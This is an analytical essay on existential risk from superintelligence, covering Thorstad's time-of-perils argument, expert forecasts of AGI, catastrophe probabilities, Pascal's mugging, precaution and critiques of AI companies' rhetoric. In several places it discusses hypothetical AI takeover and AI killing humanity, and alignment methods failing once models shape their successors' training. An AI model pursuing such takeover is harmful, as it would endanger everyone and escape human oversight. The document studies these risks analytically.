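Thorstad doubts that the usual reasons for expecting safety are strong enough. Greater international unity would make governments care about everyone's survival rather than just their own citizens', but India and China each have more than 15% of the world's population, so their reason to act would grow less than sevenfold. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at about 1 in 10,000, out of a total of 1 in 6. A colony on Mars would offer little protection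 from a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay, and some safety technologies are dangerous. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it.

Readers of Thorstad's forum version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, replied that constant risk is unrealistic, because a civilisation that survives for many centuries was probably never in so much danger. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. After ten centuries of survival, the chance that it is 20% falls from 50% to about 10%. This makes a long future more likely, but it does not increase the gain from reducing this century's risk. Halving that risk gains half a century on average, whether the world is dangerous or safe. The gain is much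 larger only in a world that is dangerous now and safe later.

Another reader made the better point that the stakes can be high even if nobody is certain of reaching safety. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 50% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still add about 80 centuries to humanity's expected future. Doubt about the time of perils therefore reduces the stakes only proportionally, and they could stay large even if safety were fairly unlikely.

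### Could superintelligence end the danger?

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils. An aligned superintelligence might detect engineered viruses before they spread, stop anyone from building a hostile AI and enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. One reader of the forum version imagines it enforcing such treaties for billions of years. Another argues that the danger from AI arises only once. If the first superintelligence did not destroy humanity, a later one would find it hard to do so, because it would face an opponent at least as capable and with a head start. All of this might happen within decades, which would make the time of perils very short.

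But the risk would have to fall extremely far. If it fell to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain about 16,000 centuries. No institution has ever kept people nearly that safe, and superintelligence would speed up the invention of new weapons. Rival superintelligences might make the world more dangerous as long as they competed.

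A single AI-enforced world order would be better able to keep the risk low, but it could also make a bad government permanent. To end the time of perils as longtermists hope, a superintelligence would therefore need to be aligned and powerful enough to stop every serious threat, and the people controlling it would have to keep a good future possible.

This affects the case for preventing nuclear war and pandemics as well as the case for making AI safe. If superintelligence would make humanity secure for millions of years, surviving until it arrives is enormously valuable, whatever the threat. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous but doubts it could ever make the world safe has much less reason to think the stakes are astronomical. Their main reason to prevent extinction is to protect people alive today and the next few generations.

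## How far can forecasts of superintelligence be trusted?

MacAskill's change of mind relied partly on forecasts that human-level AI might be three to five years away, but forecasts vary by decades. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, while the median expert on a panel the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly does not expect even AGI until about 2050.

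### What the surveys asked

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the earlier surveys, from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. But *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom ran, and people who attend such conferences probably already take high-level machine intelligence seriously.

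In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

That is human-level AI, not superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Answers to these questions have barely changed since 2016.

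The newest large source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

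The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% (80% × 50%), and the chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

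The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which implies about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by then.

### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. These respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

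The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance by fixed years, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied that it would take 34 years to reach 50%.

This makes it risky to compare surveys. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to meet than the 2023 definition, but LEAP's experts gave a slightly later date. The later date doesn't show that experts have become more cautious, because the two surveys had different respondents and LEAP's question depends on a future vote of the panel.

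Forecasts of how a panel will later vote are also easy to misread. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, it presented forecasts of how panelists would later describe AI progress as if they were probabilities of each kind of progress. It corrected this after readers objected (see the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*). Suppose every panelist thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance and expects the whole panel to agree afterwards about whether it happened. The median forecast for the share of panelists who will say "rapid" is then 0%, not 30%.

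Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from a very similar survey the year before, whereas the date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Among people who answered LEAP's question about AI's importance twice, nine months apart, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

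### How earlier forecasts have scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses the 38 of the 172 tournament questions that had known answers by mid-2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this result an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated language models' progress on three tests.

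| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (2023 survey) | About 2050 | September 2026 |
| The same (December 2024 survey) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |

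The four benchmark forecasts come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scored predictions from 421 people. Most were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They did much better than the 2022 tournament's forecasters, but they had to predict only a year ahead. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

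On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the actual results about 65 times the combined probability that the superforecasters did, if the questions are treated as independent. Rapid progress in language models affected all four, however, so they were not independent and the ratio is much weaker evidence than it looks. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued existing trends.

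In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives two reasons for having underestimated AI progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd's forecasts assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. Todd had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can reflect as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

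Famous predictions have often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. Five high-profile predictions are not a fair sample, however, and Todd considers AI company leaders only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction fits that pattern at Anthropic, where AI's share of new code had come close to 90% by May 2026.

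### Did forecasters also underrate AI's effects?

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. OpenAI also raised its rating to "high" in 2025 for the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons. Forecasters had given that only a 30% chance.

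But they did not underestimate everything. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

These results are compatible, because $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP. Revenue can grow several-fold in a year and still be too small to show up in national statistics. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks also underestimated how much customers would pay for it, but their record so far gives no reason to think they were wrong about its effect on the whole economy.

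### What a probability of catastrophe means

Interviewers often ask AI researchers for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe. The number expresses a degree of belief, since there are no past superintelligences from which to measure a frequency. Someone who says 10% should think a catastrophe is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, that single outcome could not show whether 10% was the right estimate.

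Forecasts of AI catastrophe also refer to different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave no number but in June 2023 called fears that AI could threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

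Two people who give the same probability of a catastrophe from superintelligence may disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose Ana is certain that superintelligence will arrive this century and thinks it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ben thinks it has only a 20% chance of arriving, but a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 10%. If a breakthrough then made superintelligence certain to arrive, Ben's estimate would rise to 50%, while Ana's would stay at 10%.

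Asking about separate scenarios helps with this. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the same panel also expects large benefits from rapid progress, including a ten-year jump in life expectancy. A high p(doom) therefore does not imply that AI will probably turn out badly. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

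Wording affects these risk estimates even more than it affects forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. But losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

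In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risk, so a good forecasting record is not a reason to trust one person's estimate of that risk over another's. The surveys show that many people who know AI well consider a catastrophe a serious possibility, but they cannot establish whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

### Why the disagreement is so deep

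Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend less on technical facts about AI than on beliefs about how technology changes over time. They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Transformationalists disagree about whether the transformation is inevitable or only likely. Some skeptics make long-range forecasts of slower progress, while others doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

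According to Fisher and Severini, these people disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether progress will keep accelerating. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disputed the last question. Kurzweil believes that technology as a whole grows exponentially, while Modis believes that growth follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off.

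These curves are hard to tell apart in early data. A standard S-curve falls below the matching exponential curve by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower, a gap that ordinary measurement errors could easily hide. People therefore have to rely on their views of history to choose a curve, and both kinds of curve have produced wrong forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extending the growth of coal output to human thought, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72% of people, but about 92% of Americans now use it.

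Hinton gives some support to this view of the dispute. Fisher and Severini cite his remark that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in disposition and mood rather than on technical points, and that he is "mildly depressed". They also warn that belief in inevitable AGI could help bring it about, because companies and governments that believe in it will race to build it first.

But evidence can make an answer to any of the three questions much more or less likely without proving it, so Fisher and Severini go too far in treating them as beyond scientific proof. The returns to AI research, for example, are direct evidence about whether progress will accelerate. And a machine that can design weapons or run companies would change the world even if philosophers disagreed about whether it was intelligent.

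### What evidence could still change minds

In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. Many who gave low chances argued that these problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs that current AI cannot make. The Navier–Stokes result is already strong evidence against that argument. Others had only pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and receiving the award, so they may have underestimated AI much less than their low forecasts imply.

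A skeptic can still reply that answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected that AI would take 19 years to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 17 years to be able to wire a new house. If AI could do both by 2030, it would be much harder to argue that fast progress is limited to problems with answers that are easy to check.

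Some predictions by people who expect superintelligence soon can be checked earlier. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, that would be only weak evidence against someone who had called it possible or given it a 50% chance. It would be stronger evidence if spending on chips kept growing but the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic faded.

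People who expect AGI around 2050 can avoid such a test for decades unless they also make shorter-term forecasts. LEAP's median expert expects AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. In May 2026, the best model METR had tested could already complete tasks that take a person just over three hours, roughly what both groups had predicted for the end of the year. If AI can complete eight-hour tasks well before 2028, both groups should probably predict AGI sooner.

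A smaller disaster may provide evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some panelists expect such events to make governments act before anything far worse happens, while others doubt it. An effective response to the first such event would support lower estimates of catastrophic risk than a feeble one would.

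## How much should uncertain arguments shape decisions now?

Governments and donors cannot wait for experts to agree on whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 20%, because doing nothing in the meantime is also a decision. The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to compare expected values, which makes even a small chance of preventing an enormous disaster worth a great deal of money.

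### What a 1% chance is worth

Suppose a programme has a 1% chance of preventing human extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so on average it would save 80 million lives. Charities that hand out mosquito nets in poor countries save a life for roughly $5,000. The programme could therefore cost $400 billion (80 million × $5,000) and still save as many lives per dollar, on average, as mosquito nets. Even this comparison is too favourable to nets, because malaria kills only about 600,000 people a year, so spending $400 billion on nets could not save lives at anything close to $5,000 each.

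But a 1% chance of preventing extinction is a lot to expect of one programme. That chance is the probability that extinction would otherwise happen multiplied by the probability that the programme would stop it. If the risk of extinction is 5% and the programme removes a hundredth of that risk, the chance is 5% × 1%, or 1 in 2,000. The programme would then save four million lives on average, and at a cost of $20 billion it would save as many lives per dollar as mosquito nets.

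These sums include only people alive now, but longtermists would also count future people. The table shows the highest cost at which the programme would be as cost-effective as mosquito nets, with and without 100 trillion future people included.

| Chance of preventing extinction | Counting people alive now | Counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $400 billion | $5,000 trillion |
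| 1 in 10,000 | $4 billion | $50 trillion |
| 1 in a million | $40 million | $500 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | $40 | $500,000 |

The case for spending in the top row is strong whether or not you count future people, while the case in the bottom row depends on them entirely. If a trillion trillion people were to come, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them would justify spending about 40 times the world's annual output. By this reasoning, any project with that chance of saving them would always take priority over building a hospital.

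### When tiny probabilities take over

Bostrom's short dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) illustrates this problem. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger can add happy days to his life. If the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion of them, Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can offset the change by promising more days.

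Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades "fanaticism". Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say why. In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. That seems a good trade, and so does each one after it, which again multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is about one in five billion trillion, so the person will almost certainly die that day.

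There are only three ways to respond. You can accept every trade, which is fanatical. You can stop somewhere, but then you turn down a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or you can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes your preferences intransitive. Hayden Wilkinson uses similar reasoning in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) and concludes that fanaticism may be the least bad option. Wilkinson adds that people who reject it must sometimes let their choices depend on how well life went in distant times or places they cannot affect.

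Nobody has solved this puzzle, but it matters much less for AI policy than it may seem. The trades end badly only because the probability becomes absurdly small. After the first hundred trades, the ticket still has a 90% chance of working. Someone who refuses to gamble on chances below one in a million can still spend a lot to reduce a 5% risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies to people who compare fear of AI to Pascal's mugging that the probabilities worried experts give are "very far from tiny". *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further and calls extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with today's methods. That claim may be badly wrong, but it doesn't rely on a one-in-a-trillion chance.

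One person's share in reducing a large risk can be tiny. If 10,000 people work on a programme that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction, each person's share is 1 in 20 million. A voter in a national election is in a similar position. It would be odd for everyone to give up because each share is small, when together they have a fair chance of making a difference. Governments act for millions of people, so they should consider the combined chance.

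A better objection is that the experts' probabilities are too high. Thorstad points out that human extinction is very hard to cause. Even someone who used every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so showing that AI could crash markets or misfire weapons does not show that it could cause one. This is a good reason to doubt high estimates of extinction risk, but the case for spending does not depend on extinction. A programme with a 1% chance of preventing the deaths of a tenth of humanity would save eight million lives on average. If it cost $40 billion, it would save as many lives per dollar as mosquito nets.

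### Not knowing which actions help

Calculating expected value also requires some idea of what an action will do. In "Cluelessness" (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's effects. An example of the first is helping an elderly man across the road. You delay some drivers, and one of them may conceive a different child that night as a result. That child's descendants could do enormous good or harm. Greaves thinks you can ignore such effects, because you have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones.

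Deciding is harder when you have serious reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Mosquito nets save children, but they also affect population growth, the economy and local politics, and each of these could make the distant future better or worse. The lives saved may be only a small part of the total effect.

AI safety work has the same problem. A researcher who makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the profits pay for a more powerful one. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) claims that the people who have warned most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because their warnings make AI seem so powerful. Suppose you think a research grant could cut the risk of catastrophe by as much as 0.3 percentage points or raise it by as much as 0.1, and you cannot narrow that range. The midpoint, a cut of 0.1 points,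 looks excellent, but you have no particular reason to believe it.

This kind of ignorance is worst for effects centuries away, since nobody finds out whether they guessed right. It is milder for effects on people alive now. A company that tests a model for dangerous behaviour can learn within months whether the test missed anything. But while a high risk removes the problem of Pascal's mugging, it does not remove this one. Someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe may still not know whether an American lead in AI would make it more or less likely. That person has a much stronger reason to pay for research into what works than to commit entirely to one plan.

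### Precaution

When nobody can give good probabilities, some people prefer rules that do not need them. The best known is the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. A stronger version requires anyone introducing a technology to show first that it is safe.

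Price defends the related rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments already apply this rule when they treat many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is so much worse. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' rough judgement was far closer to the actual rate than the official figure was, although they had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

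Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Making this limit a condition for building superintelligence would amount to a permanent ban. Airlines can measure such a low risk because they make about 100,000 flights a day, whereas superintelligence would arrive once. Price's limit is more useful for deciding which dangers to study. Studying a danger takes few resources, so even a very small risk can justify it, but stopping a useful technology should require a larger risk.

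The standard objection to precaution, made most forcefully by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that inaction carries risks too. Someone who consistently applied a strong precautionary rule could not take most precautions, because those may also do harm. Germany closed its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and burned more coal as a result. Economists later estimated that the extra air pollution killed around a thousand people a year.

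The same objection applies to a pause in AI development. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on a wave of investment that would be very hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring a long "AI winter". It also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

Defenders of precaution usually answer that delay, unlike extinction, is not permanent. wolajacy disagrees, but when funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, investors came back within about a decade both times. A pause that governments enforced might last longer than a loss of confidence, though they could also lift it whenever they chose. Past experience therefore suggests that a pause would do some harm but be reversible.

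### Waiting to learn more

Waiting can also make sense because you expect to learn something. Suppose a company could release a powerful system today. There is a 95% chance that it is safe and brings a benefit of 100, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous and does harm of 1,000. The expected value of releasing it is 95 − 50, or 45.

The value of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose a perfect test could show before release whether the system is safe. The company would release the system only if it passed, and the expected value would rise to 95. The test would therefore be worth up to 50, more than the 45 expected from releasing without it. If the test caught only 60% of dangerous systems, the expected value would be 95 − 20, or 75, and the test would be worth 30. If it caught none of them, the company would gain nothing by waiting for it.

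Like MacAskill in 2020, Thorstad sees a case for leaving much of the work to later, better-informed generations if the danger is distant. Those generations may also have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty. Work done too early can also become useless. AI in the 1980s followed hand-written rules, so safety methods designed for it would do little to make a modern language model safe. These are good reasons to wait if superintelligence is 50 years away, but if it is five years away, the work falls to people today.

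Nobody knows whether superintelligence is near or far off, so it helps to have options ready. A government can find out where the largest data centres are and work out how to check that one has shut down, without deciding whether to shut any. This preparation loses the government little money if superintelligence is far off, and lets it act in weeks instead of years if it is near. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says transformative AI is probably about a decade away but argues for "broad timelines", meaning that people should take a wide range of dates seriously. One mistake discussed in the interview is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

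### Measures that suit most forecasts

Another approach is to choose measures that would do fairly well whichever forecast is right. For example, protecting AI models from theft is useful whether they are about to design their own successors or are only valuable commercial software, so a government can see its value without knowing which is more likely.

The weakness of this approach is that a plan which does fairly well in every scenario may not be the best plan in any of them. The scores below are invented to show how this can happen.

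| Plan | If AGI is five years away | If AGI is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 100 | 20 |
| Slow building of institutions | 10 | 80 |
| Half of each | 50 | 50 |

One way to choose is to minimise the largest regret you could face, where regret is the gap between what your plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved. Regret could reach 60 (80 − 20) with the emergency programme and 90 (100 − 10) with the slow plan. It never exceeds 50 with the mixed plan, so this rule favours the mixed plan. But the mixed plan never has the highest expected value. The emergency programme does if the chance of AGI within five years is above 40%, and the slow plan does if it is below 40%.

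The interview with Ord describes choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact as another mistake. That criticism seems right for a single donor or researcher, who can specialise and trust others to prepare for the other possibility. A government that sets policy for a whole country has more reason to hedge, especially if it cannot tell whether the chance is above or below 40%. The two halves of a mixed plan can also help each other. For example, inspectors hired for an emergency could later staff a permanent agency. If this raised the mixed plan's score to 60 in both columns, the plan would have the highest expected value for any chance between about 29% and 50%.

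### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective measures that are hard to remove later. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime.

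Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who now works at the research nonprofit Resolution, thinks the most important evidence will arrive too late. In a 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says people can usually tell whether a model's work is good, and correct it if it is not. Once models are more intelligent than people, the models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors, so an alignment method could work well until then and fail afterwards. Irving believes the AI companies' plans might succeed, but that nobody has compelling evidence that they will.

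In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME article, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and that AI development should be paused now. He chose 50% to convey that several basic debates about AI are unresolved and will probably remain so until it is too late to change course, and he does not claim that the figure is precise.

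Irving's 50% figure does not follow from the debates being unresolved. Irving writes that the outcome depends on what AI can do, what it wants and how people act. Suppose that everyone dies only if AI is able to kill everyone, is motivated to do so and people fail to stop it. If each condition has a 50% chance and the three are independent, the probability that everyone dies is 12.5%. To reach 50%, each condition would have to be about 79% likely. The conditions are probably not independent, since a more capable AI would be harder to stop, so the probability could well be higher than 12.5%. But even 12.5% would be an intolerable risk by any ordinary standard, so there is a case for acting even if the probability is much lower than Irving's figure.

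His claim about timing matters more. If conclusive evidence cannot arrive before people have to choose, waiting for it has no value, just as waiting for the useless test had none. A pause is therefore worth having if researchers use it to learn which methods they can trust, but otherwise it mainly postpones the same risky decision. Some relevant evidence can arrive early. For example, researchers can ask people with no medical training to supervise a model that knows a lot of medicine, and see which methods of supervision catch its mistakes. Such experiments can show that a method fails even on an easier problem, although success would not prove that the method will work on a superintelligence.

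The usual objection to early action is that early rules are often bad and can last a long time. In 1865 the British Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The law was meant for heavy steam engines, but it also covered light vehicles until 1896, a decade after Karl Benz patented his motor car.

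Rules for AI could become outdated even faster. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If software efficiency triples every year, after three years a company can build an equally capable model with 1/27 of the computing power, and the rule no longer covers it. President Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months, before this could matter.

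The danger of bad rules is a reason to give them expiry dates and to start with rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to report serious incidents. It is not a good reason to do nothing, because extinction, unlike a bad rule, can't be reversed. The danger is a much stronger objection to measures that would be hard to undo. For example, a world authority with power over all large computers might use that power to prevent its own abolition, so people should want far better evidence before creating one.

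### Does talk of superintelligence serve its builders?

Some critics think AI companies have shaped the whole discussion of superintelligence. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), points out that the loudest warnings come from people building the thing they warn against. He argues that these warnings make them look like humanity's reluctant guardians, justify huge investments in companies that have yet to show steady profits, and make ordinary regulation seem trivial. If people also believe that superintelligence is inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

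The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its promised benefits are so large and vague that they can be used to justify any sacrifice. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down the climate damage from AI's energy use on the grounds that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a promised reward is so large that it seems to justify a sacrifice even if the reward is very unlikely. Here, the public makes the sacrifice. The right response is to ask how likely the benefit is and whether it could be achieved with a smaller sacrifice.

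These critics are right that executives' statements about AGI deserve suspicion. But a person's interests are a reason to check a claim, not evidence that it is false. The charge also doesn't fit everyone, since Irving wants AI companies to stop, which would not be in their investors' interest. The AI Now Institute would answer that warnings help the companies regardless of motive, because they advertise AI's power. Warnings may help the companies to some extent, but OpenAI and Anthropic also have fast-growing revenue, which is a more ordinary reason to invest in them.

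Some of the evidence the AI Now Institute gave in 2025 also looks weaker now. It endorsed the view that AI can only reflect and remix what people have already made, which is very hard to reconcile with AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a year later. It also cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and they may still prove correct.

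O'Sullivan wants some of the same things as people who fear superintelligence. He suggests that developers could be required to demonstrate safety before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. He disagrees with them mainly about who should decide. He wants workers, communities and citizens' assemblies to have real power over AI, and he worries that fear of extinction will persuade people to leave everything to experts and companies.

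### Does it distract from present harms?

O'Sullivan also argues that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from people AI already harms. He describes warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements and monitor their breaks, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who are traumatized by viewing the worst material online so that AI can learn to filter it. Meanwhile, he writes, governments set up task forces on hypothetical future systems.

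In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) offer a psychological explanation. People care more about Siberian tigers than about endangered blind mole-rats because tigers are charismatic. Extinction threats can be charismatic too, and Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, is far more gripping than climate change. Agar and Vilaça borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one thing means worrying less about another. They distinguish reasons for worry based on new evidence, such as ChatGPT's surprising abilities, from causes unrelated to evidence, such as a good film.

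That distinction is useful, but it does not show that people worry too much about superintelligence. Showing that would require an estimate of how much worry it deserves, which Agar and Vilaça say they do not attempt. A good film could also bring people's worry closer to the right level, as Agar and Vilaça accept in the case of climate change.

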